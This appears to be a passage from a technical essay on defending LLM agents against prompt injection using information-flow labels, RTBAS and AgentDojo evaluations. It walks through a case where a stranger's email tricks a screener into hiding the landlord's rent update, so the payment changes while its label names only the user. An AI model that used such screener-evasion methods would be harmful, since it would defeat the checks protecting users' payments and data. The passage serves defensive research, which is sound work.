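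Finer labels give the attacker more opportunities. Suppose Alice's payment tool allows both her and her landlord to influence payments. Her standing instruction is to pay $800, but the landlord has emailed that the rent is now $900. A stranger's email causes the screener to classify the landlord's message as irrelevant. The harness hides both emails, and the assistant pays $800. The label on the payment names only Alice, even though the stranger changed the amount. To prevent this, the screener would have to choose what to hide without reading untrusted text, or its choice would have to carry the label of everything it read. Siddiqui and colleagues' method has the same problem if untrusted messages help determine which subset it keeps.

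On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policies and lowered the task completion rate by less than two percentage points. Zhong and colleagues also wrote tasks in which an agent might accidentally leak private data. In all but one of these, the calls RTBAS ran without asking the user were the same ones an ideal screener would have run. These results show that models can often do without the hidden text. They are weaker evidence about attacks on the screener, because AgentDojo's attacks target the agent.

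An auditor can also look for influence after a run has finished, by searching the record for text that the agent paraphrased, decisions that an email prompted, and notes that carried an instruction into a later session. A search for exact copies would miss all of these. The audit can expose a missing rule or a mislabelled tool, but it comes too late to stop a payment made during the run. A finding of no influence is also only an estimate, so it doesn't justify relabelling the agent's notes as trusted.

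Deleting untrusted text can't help when the task needs it. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from the web page, so a good screener keeps the page's text and RTBAS asks the user to confirm the purchase. Similarly, the account number in Alice's invoice has a large influence on the payment by any measure, and it should if the invoice is genuine.
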